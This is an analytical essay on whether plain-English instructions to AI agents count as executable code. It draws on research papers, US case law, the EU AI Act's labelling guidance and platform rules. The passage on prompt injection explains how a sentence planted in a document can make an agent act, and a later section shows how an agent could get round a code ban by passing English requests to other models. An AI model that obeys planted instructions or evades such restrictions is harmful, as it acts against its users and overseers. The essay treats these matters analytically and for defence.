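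These figures measure whether the agent took the required steps in the required order, and GPT-5 judged this against lists of requirements that experts had checked. An agent that performed the check for patient data but got the answer wrong would still count as following the procedure. In a separate test of complete tasks, which gives a better idea of the practical benefit, compiling the skills raised the share of checks passed by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. On the 11 skills, three of the models also used 21 to 45% fewer tokens, but Llama used more than twice as many because it completed steps that it had previously left out.

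Dijkstra expected that a world that had started with English would develop a way to move from it to a well-defined formal system, and SIGIL resembles that. With Claude Opus 5 as the compiler, 83.7% of the mandatory requirements became part of the program's structure, but the rest remained English instructions that a model still has to follow.

### Does any difference make English non-executable?

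English is more ambiguous than code, its results vary more, the model may refuse to follow it, and much depends on which model is used. Each is a good reason to prefer a script for some jobs, but none is enough to show that a model doesn't really execute the text.

The archive sentence is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether a report's age is measured from its creation, its last change or the date on its first page. It also doesn't specify whether a spreadsheet is a report. The script avoids both questions by using the time of the last change and moving only PDFs. A model has to choose an interpretation, and if it chooses wrong, it still moves files, but the wrong ones. Programming languages also leave some behavior undefined. The C standard, for instance, doesn't define what happens when a program adds 1 to the largest number that a signed integer variable can hold. Such a program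 is still a program, even though compilers may treat it differently.

Results vary because models usually choose their tokens at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this a reason never to let a model decide the order of steps when people already know the right order. In their example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. A model controlling the steps may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop too early, whereas a three-line loop visits all eight. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes still add up over enough steps. Qi and colleagues let code control the steps of an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its judgements, and the agent scored 86.8% on the OSWorld desktop tasks in at most 15 steps. The published score for the same model when it controlled the steps itself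 was 72.1%, with up to 100 steps, although that agent may have differed in other ways.

Their argument is convincing for fixed procedures, but it concerns reliability. Unpredictable results don't stop something from being a program either. Games and scientific simulations use random numbers on purpose, and a program whose parts run at the same time can behave differently from run to run, depending on which part finishes first.

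Refusal looks like a more plausible dividing line, but models and conventional interpreters can both refuse instructions. A model may decline an instruction it judges harmful, a shell won't run a command without the necessary permission, and Python rejects a script with a missing bracket. The shell and Python follow rules that people can look up, whereas a model's refusal depends on how it interprets the request. That makes the model's refusal harder to predict but sometimes more useful, because it can stop obvious mistakes, as the people Dijkstra criticized had wanted machines to do. A refusal prevents execution on that occasion but doesn't show that the text was never executable, just as the archive script is still a program when a locked folder keeps it from running.

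The strongest reason to separate English from programming languages is that the effect of an English instruction depends on the model interpreting it. Code depends on its interpreter too. `find reports` does one thing on Linux and another on Windows, and many Python 2 scripts fail in Python 3. But Python has documentation that determines which behaviour is correct, whereas no document shows which of two models has malfunctioned if they interpret "older than 30 days" differently. By Raymond Turner's standard, a programming language needs an account of what each construct means, so English isn't one. A rule that defined code by its language could reasonably exclude English for this reason, but a rule that defined code by execution could not, because the files move whether or not anyone can prove they were the right ones.

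A Python script counts as executable even though the processor runs the Python runtime, which interprets the script. Plain-language instructions can be executable in the same way, even though the harness executes only the tool calls that a model produces from them. A model does contribute far more of its own knowledge than a language runtime does, especially if the instruction is as vague as "tidy up the office files". But the amount an interpreter contributes is a poor test of whether its input is executable, because a `mkfs` command has only two words and the program behind it does everything else.

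### Data and instructions in the same text

Unlike the archive script, a model may also treat the data it works on as instructions. The script moves a report regardless of its contents. If a model opens the same report to check its date and finds the sentence "Keep this file in the reports folder", it may leave the file there, even though the person who set up the job didn't write that sentence.

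Security specialists call this *prompt injection* when someone does it deliberately. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against the obvious comparison with SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old in which a person types text into a field on a website and the database executes part of it as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a programmer can properly fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

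A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document all become tokens in one prompt, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train a model to prioritize certain instructions, but David C describes these measures as an attempt to impose the distinction on a technology that doesn't have it. They make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Blocking suspicious phrases is even less effective, because people can reword an instruction in endless ways.

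Turing's universal machine also keeps its program and its data on one tape, so mixing them isn't new. Conventional software adds a boundary on top of the shared memory, and in a database, the parser enforces it. David C therefore suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that an outsider may be able to mislead, and limiting what the model can do. When a model processes a stranger's email, for instance, it should have no more access to tools than the stranger would.

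David C warns that the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompts. His warning matters because English in a prompt can do harm when a sentence in a document causes an agent to act. Criminals also use plain language to produce actions. In 2025, security researchers found malware that carries prompts in place of part of its code and relies on a language model to supply the missing behaviour.

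### One agent instructing another

An agent that passes on the archive sentence uses the other agent much as a program uses a function. It sends text, waits, and gets a result without seeing the steps. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a parent agent describes a task in words and specifies a folder and a condition for when the work is finished. The software then starts a second agent and chooses its tools and skills. The effect of the sentence depends heavily on these additions. With access to a shell, the second agent can turn the sentence into a script. The first agent has then caused a script to be written without writing any code itself, which is a problem for anyone drafting a ban. With only `move_file`, the second agent has to move the reports one by one.

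Compiled skills can contain the same kind of request. The skill for patient data requires the agent to consult a specialist reviewer if an automatically written summary could affect a clinical decision. SIGIL's program can ensure that the review happens, but it leaves the steps to the reviewing agent. The program therefore contains an English instruction where conventional software would call a function.

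Qi and colleagues would make agents work more like functions. In their design, an agent returns its answer in a fixed format instead of holding an open-ended conversation with the agent that called it. The fixed format makes failures easier to detect, though an answer in the right format may still be wrong. If the answer is missing or has the wrong form, the program can try again or use another model.

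### People as interpreters

Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for people who did long calculations by hand from written instructions. Turing modelled his machine on a person doing this work with pencil and squared paper. Lewandowski and colleagues treat such work as the first of three ages of computation. In their scheme, a person follows a book and uses paper as memory, an electronic computer follows a program and uses memory chips, and a language model follows a prompt and uses a string of text.

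A clerk with pencil and paper could apply the 2,027 rules that Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini gave to Gemini without knowing what the symbols meant or what the calculation was for. By the test of execution, the rules would be a program and the clerk would be its interpreter.

The archive email leaves the clerk more freedom. A sensible person might leave a report where it is because a colleague is still working on it, or ask whether drafts count. The office could remove most of this freedom by writing the instruction differently: "At five o'clock, sort the reports folder by date, select every PDF from before the date on the noticeboard, and drag the selection to the archive folder." A clerk who does exactly that is doing the storage service's job. Whether people use their own judgement or follow instructions mechanically can also matter in law, as a US appeals court found in a case about trading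 software. Even with the stricter instructions, a clerk who finds that the archive folder has been set to empty itself every Friday can stop and ask about it, while the scheduled script will still move the reports there at two in the morning.

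## How have laws and rules drawn the line around code?

Lawmakers and judges have had to define code for decades, to settle who owns a program, who is guilty of damaging a computer, and what people may publish. Like the philosophers, they have relied on form, purpose and execution, but none of the rules below depends on computational power. Some rules don't define code at all and depend only on what a text does. Each definition suits the problem its drafters faced, and some give odd results when applied to an agent.

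### Two American statutes

Since 1980, US copyright law has defined a computer program as a set of statements or instructions "to be used directly or indirectly in a computer" to bring about a certain result. The definition depends on purpose and doesn't mention programming languages. The word "indirectly" covers source code that must be compiled before a processor can use it. The archive script, the shell command and the storage rule all fit the definition. Read literally, it also covers the English sentence when an agent sends it to another model, since the sentence is an instruction for use in a computer and its result is a folder of archived reports. The email to the clerk is for use by a person, although a lawyer might argue that a clerk who moves files with a mouse is using the email "indirectly in a computer".

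Congress could define programs broadly because little in copyright law depends on the definition. Copyright protects both programs and ordinary prose as literary works, so calling an email a program would hardly change its author's rights. The best-known special rule for programs lets the owner of a copy make a backup. Most limits on protection come from other parts of the law. Copyright covers a program's wording but not its method, and a one-line command is usually too short to qualify. Under a ban on code, by contrast, whether an agent could send a given text would depend entirely on the definition.

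The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer crime, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. The Act doesn't define any of these four nouns, but this provision can apply whether or not a text counts as code, because a text that isn't a program, code or a command is still information.

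This test concerns the effect of the text. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and any kind of text can cause it. In 2011 a federal appeals court let the home builder Pulte Homes sue a labour union under this provision over thousands of phone calls and emails that the company said had clogged its systems. The messages were ordinary speech and writing between people. A sentence hidden in a document to make somebody else's agent delete files would also qualify, and no court would have to decide whether English can be code.

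However, the text of a command alone doesn't show whether anyone has committed a crime. An office that erases its own spare disk with `mkfs` does nothing wrong, but a stranger who sends the same command to the same computer may be committing a felony. A prosecutor can investigate ownership, permission and intent after the damage, while someone who has to approve or block the command before it runs may have only its text to judge by.

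### Source code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, so people whose code the government restricted began to argue that code is speech. The early cases concerned encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can unscramble them. In the 1990s, US rules required a licence to export such software, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. The rules exempted printed books, so a programmer could mail a printed program abroad but needed a licence to post the same code online, even though a reader could type the printed code into a computer.

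Three appeals courts ruled on whether code is speech between 1999 and 2001, and lawyers often cite the rulings together for the principle that all code is speech. Krause (2026), a judge on another appeals court, reviewed the rulings in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* and found that they disagree about what makes code speech.

In *Bernstein* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption algorithm without a licence. The court distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, the machine language meant for computers. The majority held that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because it let them state their hypotheses precisely and review one another's work. It gave no opinion on object code. A dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.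 The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

In *Junger* (2000), another professor challenged the same export rules. The court went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They thought the fact that source code also makes computers do things mattered at a later stage, when a court considers whether the government has a good enough reason for its rule. *Junger* comes close to a test of form, since any source code qualifies whatever its author does with it.

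*Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The defendant had posted its source code and object code online, despite a federal law against distributing such tools. The court focused on the recipient. It held that a programmer's communication with a computer is never protected speech, while communication with a program's user may or may not be. Code that one programmer sends to another is presumed to be speech, even if it is object code. By this reasoning, the archive script is speech in a blog post for programmers but not when it goes to the Python runtime. The test of execution divides the two cases the same way.

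The court in *Corley* nevertheless upheld the law. It held that the defendant's code was speech insofar as other programmers could learn from it, but that the code's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc was not speech. The law applied to the code because of that ability. The government can therefore regulate what code does even when the code also expresses something.

Supporters of the defendant tried to show that nobody could draw a line between the program and a description of it. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who testified for the defence, collected versions of the DVD program on a website. They included the program in the language C, the same procedure in plain English, a translation into a programming language that Touretzky had invented and that had no compiler, and a long poem in haiku by the programmer Seth Schoen that explained how to do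 the decryption. A judge who banned the C program but not the poem would have to decide which of the other versions to ban.

The collection shows that the information in a program can survive translation into forms that nobody would call code, but that doesn't mean the law must treat all the versions alike. The law often draws lines across gradual differences, as it does with speed limits. The C program could unlock a DVD as soon as somebody compiled it, whereas a competent programmer first had to spend time turning the poem into code. That practical difference has since shrunk, because a language model can write the C program from the English version in less time than a person needs to read it. Anyone with an agent can now get a working program almost as easily from either version.

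### Commands to customers

*Corley*'s rule about communication with a program's users came from a case the year before, in which the text was a series of instructions to people. AVCO, a company wholly owned by Anthony Vartuli, sold a system called Recurrence for trading currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency later at a price fixed now. Two of its five versions were books, and the other three were programs on disk. A customer entered current market prices, and the program displayed signals to buy or sell Swiss franc or Japanese yen contracts. The customer could then call a broker and read the order off the screen.

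AVCO's advertisements instructed customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and listed a "lack of ego" as something customers needed. AVCO also claimed that Recurrence had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without disclosing that the trades were hypothetical. Real trading with the system led to substantial losses. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued AVCO for fraud and for failing to register as a trading advisor.

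The registration question was harder than the fraud question, because the Constitution doesn't protect fraud in advertising. If the signals were protected speech, requiring registration before issuing them would be a *prior restraint*, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken, and US courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. Sack (2000), in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, concluded that the signals weren't protected speech.

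The reason was how customers were supposed to use the words, not that a computer had produced them. Sack observed that *Leaves of Grass* is protected speech whether people read it on paper or on a screen. AVCO had sold Recurrence as an automatic system, not as a newsletter or a learning program. The customer was to be "an automaton, mechanically following Recurrence's commands", so the signals resembled an audible command that starts or stops a machine. They were meant to cause action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient".

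This is a test of purpose, applied to a human interpreter. It depends on how the seller expected customers to behave, not on what they did. Many evidently used their own judgement, since AVCO itself objected that the Commission's evidence of poor results came from people who hadn't followed the system. The ruling is also limited to Recurrence as AVCO marketed it. The trial court had barred the defendants from distributing the program even as speech, and the appeals court held that part of the order unconstitutional because the trial court hadn't first considered the rules on prior restraint. The same software might therefore be protected if someone sold it for study. One of the three judges agreed with the result on registration but didn't join the constitutional reasoning.

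The archive email to the clerk leaves room for judgement, so it looks more like ordinary speech than like a Recurrence signal. The stricter version, which tells the clerk exactly what to select and where to drag it, is closer to a Recurrence signal. *Vartuli* gives a rule-maker a precedent for treating orders to a person like orders to a machine if the person is supposed to obey without thinking, though it doesn't make either email a program. But a lot of harmless workplace writing, such as a checklist for closing a shop, also asks people to obey without thinking.

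### A law against files for printing guns

The most thorough recent ruling on these questions concerns files for 3D printers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making gun parts and the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing the files for use by the state's residents. The legislature passed a law on the subject that November.

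New Jersey law makes it a crime for anyone without a manufacturer's registration or licence to print a gun, and a crime to distribute certain files to such a person in the state. The files must be "digital instructions" in the form of "computer-aided design files or other code or instructions". They must also be "stored and displayed in electronic format as a digital model" and be files that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a firearm or one of its parts. The state's definition of distribution, reproduced in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), covers lending, displaying, advertising and attempting to distribute, as well as selling.

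The phrase about a digital model is a test of form, while the one about programming a printer is a test of possible effect, so the distributor can be guilty even if nobody prints anything.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law was too vague to be valid. Under US law, a criminal statute is void for vagueness if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that it invites discriminatory enforcement. The challengers admitted that the law clearly covered some of their files, but they objected to the words "may be used" because a file that one programmer may use "can be totally useless to another".

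Krause and the other two judges rejected this argument. They held that the Constitution has never required perfect clarity, and that the law covers only a narrow category of files, which excludes the vast majority of code and file formats. Within that category, it covers only files that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Whether a file qualifies depends on what it can do, regardless of its other uses or a particular programmer's skill. In Krause's account, a law is vague when nobody can say precisely which fact must be proved. What a file can do may be hard to determine in some cases, but it is a question of fact, and juries decide technical questions of fact every day. In a close case, the defendant is protected by the requirement that prosecutors prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

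This answers a common objection, that a ban on code must fail because some texts are hard to classify. A US court can accept a definition with difficult cases at the edges. But New Jersey's law is clear mainly because it also requires a digital model and a printable gun, which narrow the very broad words "code or instructions". A general ban on code would have neither requirement. The narrow wording also leaves gaps. A written description of a gun isn't displayed as a digital model, so the law doesn't seem to cover it, even if an AI system could produce the design file from the description.

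### When is code speech?

The challengers also argued that all computer code is protected speech. Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that nobody can assume it does. Anyone claiming that protection must show that the use the law restricts involves expressing or communicating ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, isn't covered.

Krause therefore rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. Playing and composing are always expressive, and writing a score can't by itself make a purely inexpressive task happen. (Even a player piano only plays music.) The opinion borrows two examples from the law professor Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach bank robbery, and kicking someone in the shins communicates the concept of doing so, yet neither is protected speech. Krause also relied on cases in which courts treated navigational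 charts as products, like compasses, because people follow them without questioning them. The reasoning in *Vartuli* is similar.

The court named five considerations for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a particular piece of code:

1. the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use the code in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
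3. who is communicating through the code and who is supposed to receive the communication, for example another person or a machine;
4. whether the code's purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
5. what the code communicates, if anything.

If an agent passes the archive script to the Python runtime, nearly every consideration suggests that the script is functional code. It goes to a machine, it exists to move files, and perhaps no person will ever read it. If a teacher puts the same script in a textbook, its recipient, purpose and message all change. The considerations combine form, execution and purpose, but the court didn't say how much weight to give each one.

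The court didn't apply the considerations to Defense Distributed's files either, because the complaint contained too little information. It listed many file formats but didn't explain which ones were design files, what the files conveyed or how people used them. New Jersey's statute doesn't restrict some of the files, which were plain text about federal gun laws. The challengers had declined the trial court's offer to let them add details, so the appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of the case. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal article, calls the ruling a significant contribution to First Amendment law even though the challengers lost on their pleadings.

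Krause conceded that the files at issue may not "fit neatly" into the categories of source code and object code. The complaint divided them into computer-aided design (CAD) files, which aren't ready for a printer, and computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files, which are. A design file mostly describes a shape, and is neither a program that a person wrote in a programming language nor the machine code that a compiler would produce from one. Krause added that different formats could raise different issues, but left the matter open.

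The distinction is shaky for more ordinary texts too. According to the opinion, a computer can't use source code until it has been compiled into object code, and Python is one of the source-code languages it lists. But the usual Python runtime runs a script without turning it into machine code. People can read an English instruction to a model, as they can source code, and the model interprets it directly. The opinion also describes code as something a programmer prepares. That was a safe assumption in the 1991 case it cites, but it doesn't hold for an agent's output.

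Blackman and Flores, the challengers' lawyers, stress that the files "do not self-execute". A person still needs other software, a printer, materials and some judgement to make a gun. This is true, but every text needs an interpreter, so by this standard no code would execute itself. It is more useful to ask how much a person still has to do after receiving the file.

People who publish gun designs have made that point in another case. California has similar restrictions, and its attorney general has sued the websites CTRLPEW and The Gatalog over their files. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reports that CTRLPEW's owner and others have in turn sued California in federal court in Florida. They argue that their files aren't G-code, the notation that specifies a printer's movements. Users must first run a file through a slicer,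 a program that converts the shape into movements, and must make many choices along the way. A slicer does for a design file roughly what a compiler does for source code, so the argument resembles a claim that source code is harmless until someone compiles it.

The Florida plaintiffs also describe their files as digital sculptures containing political jokes, including a gun design that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. Krause found this sort of detail missing from Defense Distributed's complaint. If the court accepts the description, it would face the problem in *Corley* again, because a file could be both satire and a working gun design.

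### The Supreme Court petition

On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take their case. According to Blackman and Flores, *Junger* and Krause disagree about when a court should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, a court first treats communicative code as speech and considers its function later, when it weighs the government's reasons. Under Krause's approach, the code's function can keep the First Amendment from applying at all, so the government may never have to give its reasons.

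The Supreme Court hasn't yet decided whether to hear the case. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The justices were due to consider the petition on 9 October, but on 24 September the Court asked the state for a response. Such a request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court turns down most petitions even then. New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

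The justices may instead be interested in whether the case belonged in New Jersey, a question the petition also raises. A Texas court had transferred the case there, and the appeals court for Texas later held that the transfer was unlawful. The justices could settle that dispute without addressing whether code is speech.

### Europe's labels for AI-generated content

The European Union has had to define code for AI systems that write it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's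 worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the Act define text as characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and understand. Most source code would meet that definition, so the Commission exempts it separately. It defines source code as content in "a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language" that is intended for a computing system to interpret, compile or execute. This settles the disputed cases of HTML and SQL by counting both as source code. The Commission explicitly lists SQL, along with scripts, infrastructure as code, and configuration in YAML or JSON. English comments are exempt if they are an integral part of the source code.

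The Commission separately exempts output that goes only from machine to machine and that software processes automatically, without any exposure to people. It gives communication between agents as one example. This exemption depends on the recipient, so it applies to plain English as well as JSON. A related passage exempts agents' actions that people aren't meant to perceive directly, such as a request to a website.

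The exemptions follow from the purpose of the marks. They exist to help people tell AI-generated content from other content, and so to reduce deception and manipulation. Content that no person is meant to interpret, check or act on can't mislead anybody in that way. For the seven versions of the archive task, the results are as follows:

| The agent's output | Needs a mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
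| Python script | No | Source code |
| Shell command | No | Source code |
| Tool calls | No | Actions that people don't perceive directly |
| Storage rule | No | Source code, in a configuration language |
| Clicks and keystrokes | No | Actions that people don't perceive directly |
| English sentence to another model | No | Machine-to-machine output, if no person sees it |
| English sentence to the clerk | Yes, if the agent wrote it | Text for a person to read |

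The Commission requires a mark on the same English sentence in one case but not in the other, without deciding whether English can be code. If the agent merely forwards a sentence that its user typed, the sentence isn't AI-generated and needs no mark in either case. The exemptions also overlap, which makes them easy to apply. A company doesn't have to decide whether a tool call in JSON is source code, a message between machines or an action, because none of the three needs a mark.

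The Commission puts the script and the sentence sent to another model on one side of its line, and the clerk's email on the other. A ban on code that permitted plain-language delegation couldn't use the same line, because it would have to separate the script from the sentence to the model, which the Commission didn't have to do.

People also read code, which complicates the Commission's reasoning. The exemption for source code applies even when a programmer reviews an agent's script, interprets it and acts on it, because the definition depends only on whether the code is intended for a computing system. The exemption for messages between machines is stricter and applies only while no person perceives the output. If a developer opens a log and reads the English instruction that one agent sent to another, the instruction may lose its exemption even though its wording and effect haven't changed.

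The law firm William Fry advises that comments inside source code are likely to be exempt, but that separate explanations and documentation from the same system are not. It adds that the precise boundary remains uncertain. A context file such as `AGENTS.md` could fall on either side, because its main reader is a model, but it isn't part of any program's source code and the people working on the project read it too.

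The guidelines only interpret the AI Act, so a court could disagree with them. The European Commission approved the text in July as a draft that would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were available. According to the official page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the Commission has now adopted them, and they are available there in more than 20 languages.

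### Apple and Gentoo

Private organizations can define code for their own purposes without having to satisfy the First Amendment. Apple reviews apps before offering them in its App Store, and its guidelines forbid an app to download, install or execute code that introduces or changes features of that app or of other apps. The rule prevents a developer from getting a harmless app approved and then changing what it does, much as someone could change the script that an approved hook runs.

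Apple's rule applies only to code, and whether code is forbidden depends mainly on whether it changes what the app can do. Apple has allowed exceptions for interpreted code that doesn't change the app's primary purpose or bypass the phone's security, and for apps that teach programming, if users can see and edit all the source code.

This rule is hard to apply to AI app builders. Their users describe an app in English, a model writes it, and the builder runs the result. If it runs inside the builder, new code has given an approved app functions that no reviewer has seen. The developer could instead open the result in an ordinary web browser, which would give the user much the same app and leave the builder as Apple approved it.

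Apple's ban on downloading code also leaves a gap because it applies only to "code". Suppose an assistant app sends each request to a model on the developer's servers, along with a page of English instructions. The developer can edit that page to turn a recipe assistant into one that gives investment advice. No new code has reached the phone, so the ban doesn't apply, although a user would say that the app's features had changed. Other Apple rules, such as those against hidden features, might cover this because they don't mention code.

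Open-source projects worry instead about where their code comes from. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system maintained by volunteers, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The ban covers any "content", so Gentoo doesn't have to decide whether a build file or a page of documentation is code. It applies only to contributions to Gentoo itself, so the project can still distribute programs whose developers used AI. A wider ban would have been very hard to keep, because a Linux system consists largely of other people's software.

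Gentoo's rule depends on a text's origin, which the text itself doesn't reliably reveal. The archive script would look the same if a volunteer had typed it, so the project relies largely on its contributors' honesty. Someone who runs an agent knows where every output came from, because the harness receives it directly from the model. A rule like Gentoo's would therefore be easy to enforce on an agent, but it would forbid the script, the tool calls and the email to the clerk alike, since the model wrote them all.

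## Can a ban on code generation be defined for an agent?

A rule like Gentoo's would prevent an agent from doing anything, since an agent acts only by writing. A ban on code therefore has to specify in advance which of an agent's outputs are forbidden and which are allowed.

### Five bans and seven outputs

Here are five candidates. Each forbids an agent to produce:

1. text in any programming language on a published list, such as Python, C, JavaScript and bash;
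2. text in any Turing-complete language;
3. text meant for a machine;
4. text that will be executed;
5. text that builds or changes software.

For the seven versions of the archive task, the results are these:

| The agent's output | Listed languages | Turing-complete languages | Meant for a machine | Will be executed | Builds or changes software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python script | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
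| Shell command | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Tool calls | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Storage rule | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Clicks and keystrokes | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| English sentence to another model | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the model complies | Depends on the model |
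| English sentence to the clerk | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden, if the clerk complies | Allowed |

The list of languages gives a definite answer in every row, and software can easily enforce it if it also checks the arguments of tool calls. But the list leaves the agent five other ways to do the job, and it covers only languages somebody has thought of. An agent could write the script in a notation it had just invented. Such a notation used to be useless until someone wrote a compiler for it, but a language model can often follow a new notation from a short explanation.

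A ban on Turing-complete languages also covers languages it doesn't list, but it is unclear whether it covers English. People can describe any computation in English, and a person with enough time and paper could carry it out. If that makes English Turing-complete, the ban forbids the email about the reports and even "Good morning", because it applies to any text in the language, however simple. If only a language with exact rules of meaning can be Turing-complete, English doesn't qualify because it has no such rules, and the ban would allow an agent to write out an entire algorithm in it.

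A ban on text meant for a machine would reduce an agent to a chatbot that can act only through people. It couldn't even look up the weather, because a search query is text meant for a machine. The agent could still email a clerk, but if it attached a Python script, the ban would depend on what the clerk was meant to do with it. It would cover a script the clerk was meant to run, but not the same script sent to help the clerk learn Python.

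If the ban covers text that will be executed, the agent's compliance depends on what others do with its output. An email asking a clerk to move reports breaks the ban only if the clerk moves them, which the agent can't know when it writes the email. A summary written for a manager also becomes executable output if another agent later reads it and acts on one of its sentences. Banning text that could be executed removes the dependence on later events, but the ban would then cover almost any text because, as Suber argued, there could be a machine to run almost anything.

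The ban on building or changing software comes closest to the fear of self-improvement. It separates the script from the shell command, although they move the same files, because the script is a new program that someone can keep. (A scheduler entry containing the command would be a doubtful case, like the storage rule, which changes what a service does every night without touching the service's code.)

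Plain English can change software too, if a developer uses it as training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model trained on text from before 1931. They used old etiquette manuals and cookbooks to teach it to hold a conversation. They then had one Claude model rate its answers and another chat with it, and trained it further on the results. Claude's ratings and chat messages changed software, although neither had to be in a programming language. A ban that covered such text would have to cover nearly everything a model writes, because any of it may end up in a training set.

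### Spellings and effects

A ban can be perfectly clear and still achieve very little. Let *B* be the set of banned texts. For an interpreter *I* and a text *t*, let *I*(*t*) be the effect when *I* acts on *t*. Let *R* be the set of interpreters the agent can reach, including those it reaches only through another one, as when a shell starts Python. Now suppose that for every text *b* in *B* and every *I* in *R*, there is a text *p* outside *B* and an interpreter *J* in *R* with

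*J*(*p*) = *I*(*b*)

The ban then rules out some ways of writing an instruction without preventing its effect. In the archive task, *b* might be the Python script, run by the Python runtime *I*, and *p* the English sentence, carried out by *J*, a second model with access to the files. Either way, the old reports end up in the archive.

One repair is to also ban everything that *J* follows. This is easy if *J* is a storage service, because it accepts only rules with a few specific fields, which a filter can catch. But if *J* is a language model, it follows requests in any wording and in every language it has learned. Even "the reports folder is getting rather full" may be enough to make it act. *B* then contains nearly all language, as it does under the ban on text that will be executed.

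A narrower ban would cover only the texts that lead *J* to a forbidden effect, but enforcing it would require predicting what *J* does with each text. Rice's theorem rules out a general method that predicts this perfectly for programs, and even experienced developers can't reliably predict what a model will do with a prompt.

A ban on code therefore has a definite meaning only for a fixed set of interpreters. If an agent has only `list_files` and `move_file`, anyone can work out what its outputs can do, and forbidding Python adds nothing because there is nothing to run it. Once the user gives the agent an email account, it can ask someone else for a script, so the same wording now allows more. Users often add tools, so whoever drafts the ban would have to review it each time.

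The argument applies even if the agent isn't trying to get round the ban and sends the English sentence only because that is the easiest way to do the job. But it depends on *J*(*p*) and *I*(*b*) being the same in every respect that matters. If it matters how long the job takes, how often it goes wrong, or whether a model has to be present, English and Python may not be equivalent.

### If no model may write code

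The argument is much weaker if the ban applies to every model. The English sentence can replace the script because the second model is allowed to write the script. If that model is banned too, passing the sentence to more models under the same ban doesn't help. The models could still move the reports one at a time with tool calls, but they couldn't do a job that needs a program.

A ban on code generation would have to cover much ordinary activity, because agents routinely delegate work. An agent with access to even one unrestricted model could ask that model to write the code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company lets models delegate work to other agents in part of its training and testing. A company that runs all of its own agents could put them under one rule and block their access to outside models. A government would find this much harder,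 because anyone can download the weights of a capable model and run it privately.

Conventional software can also turn permitted text into code. In SIGIL, the system that compiles skills, a model only describes the procedure and conventional software writes the program. Website builders produce code from menu choices. Even a ban that covers every model has to treat these tools as interpreters and the descriptions they accept as code.

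The agent could also ask a person to write the program, such as a clerk who knows Python or a freelancer hired by email. On Tegmark's reasoning, the ban hasn't failed in that case, because a person still does the work at human speed. It would fail if that person pasted the request into an unrestricted model and ran the result without reading it.

Drafters who can bind only some models might instead forbid an agent from getting anyone else to write code. This would clearly cover "Please write a Python script that archives old reports." The sentence in the archive task is harder to classify because it doesn't mention a script. The second model could do the job with or without writing one, and the first model may never get any indication of whether the second wrote one.

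### If the other routes are slow or unreliable

A model that follows the English sentence every night will sometimes get it wrong. If it succeeds 99% of the time, independently each night, it has less than a 3% chance of going a year without a mistake. Any bug in a tested script will be the same every night, so someone can find and fix it.

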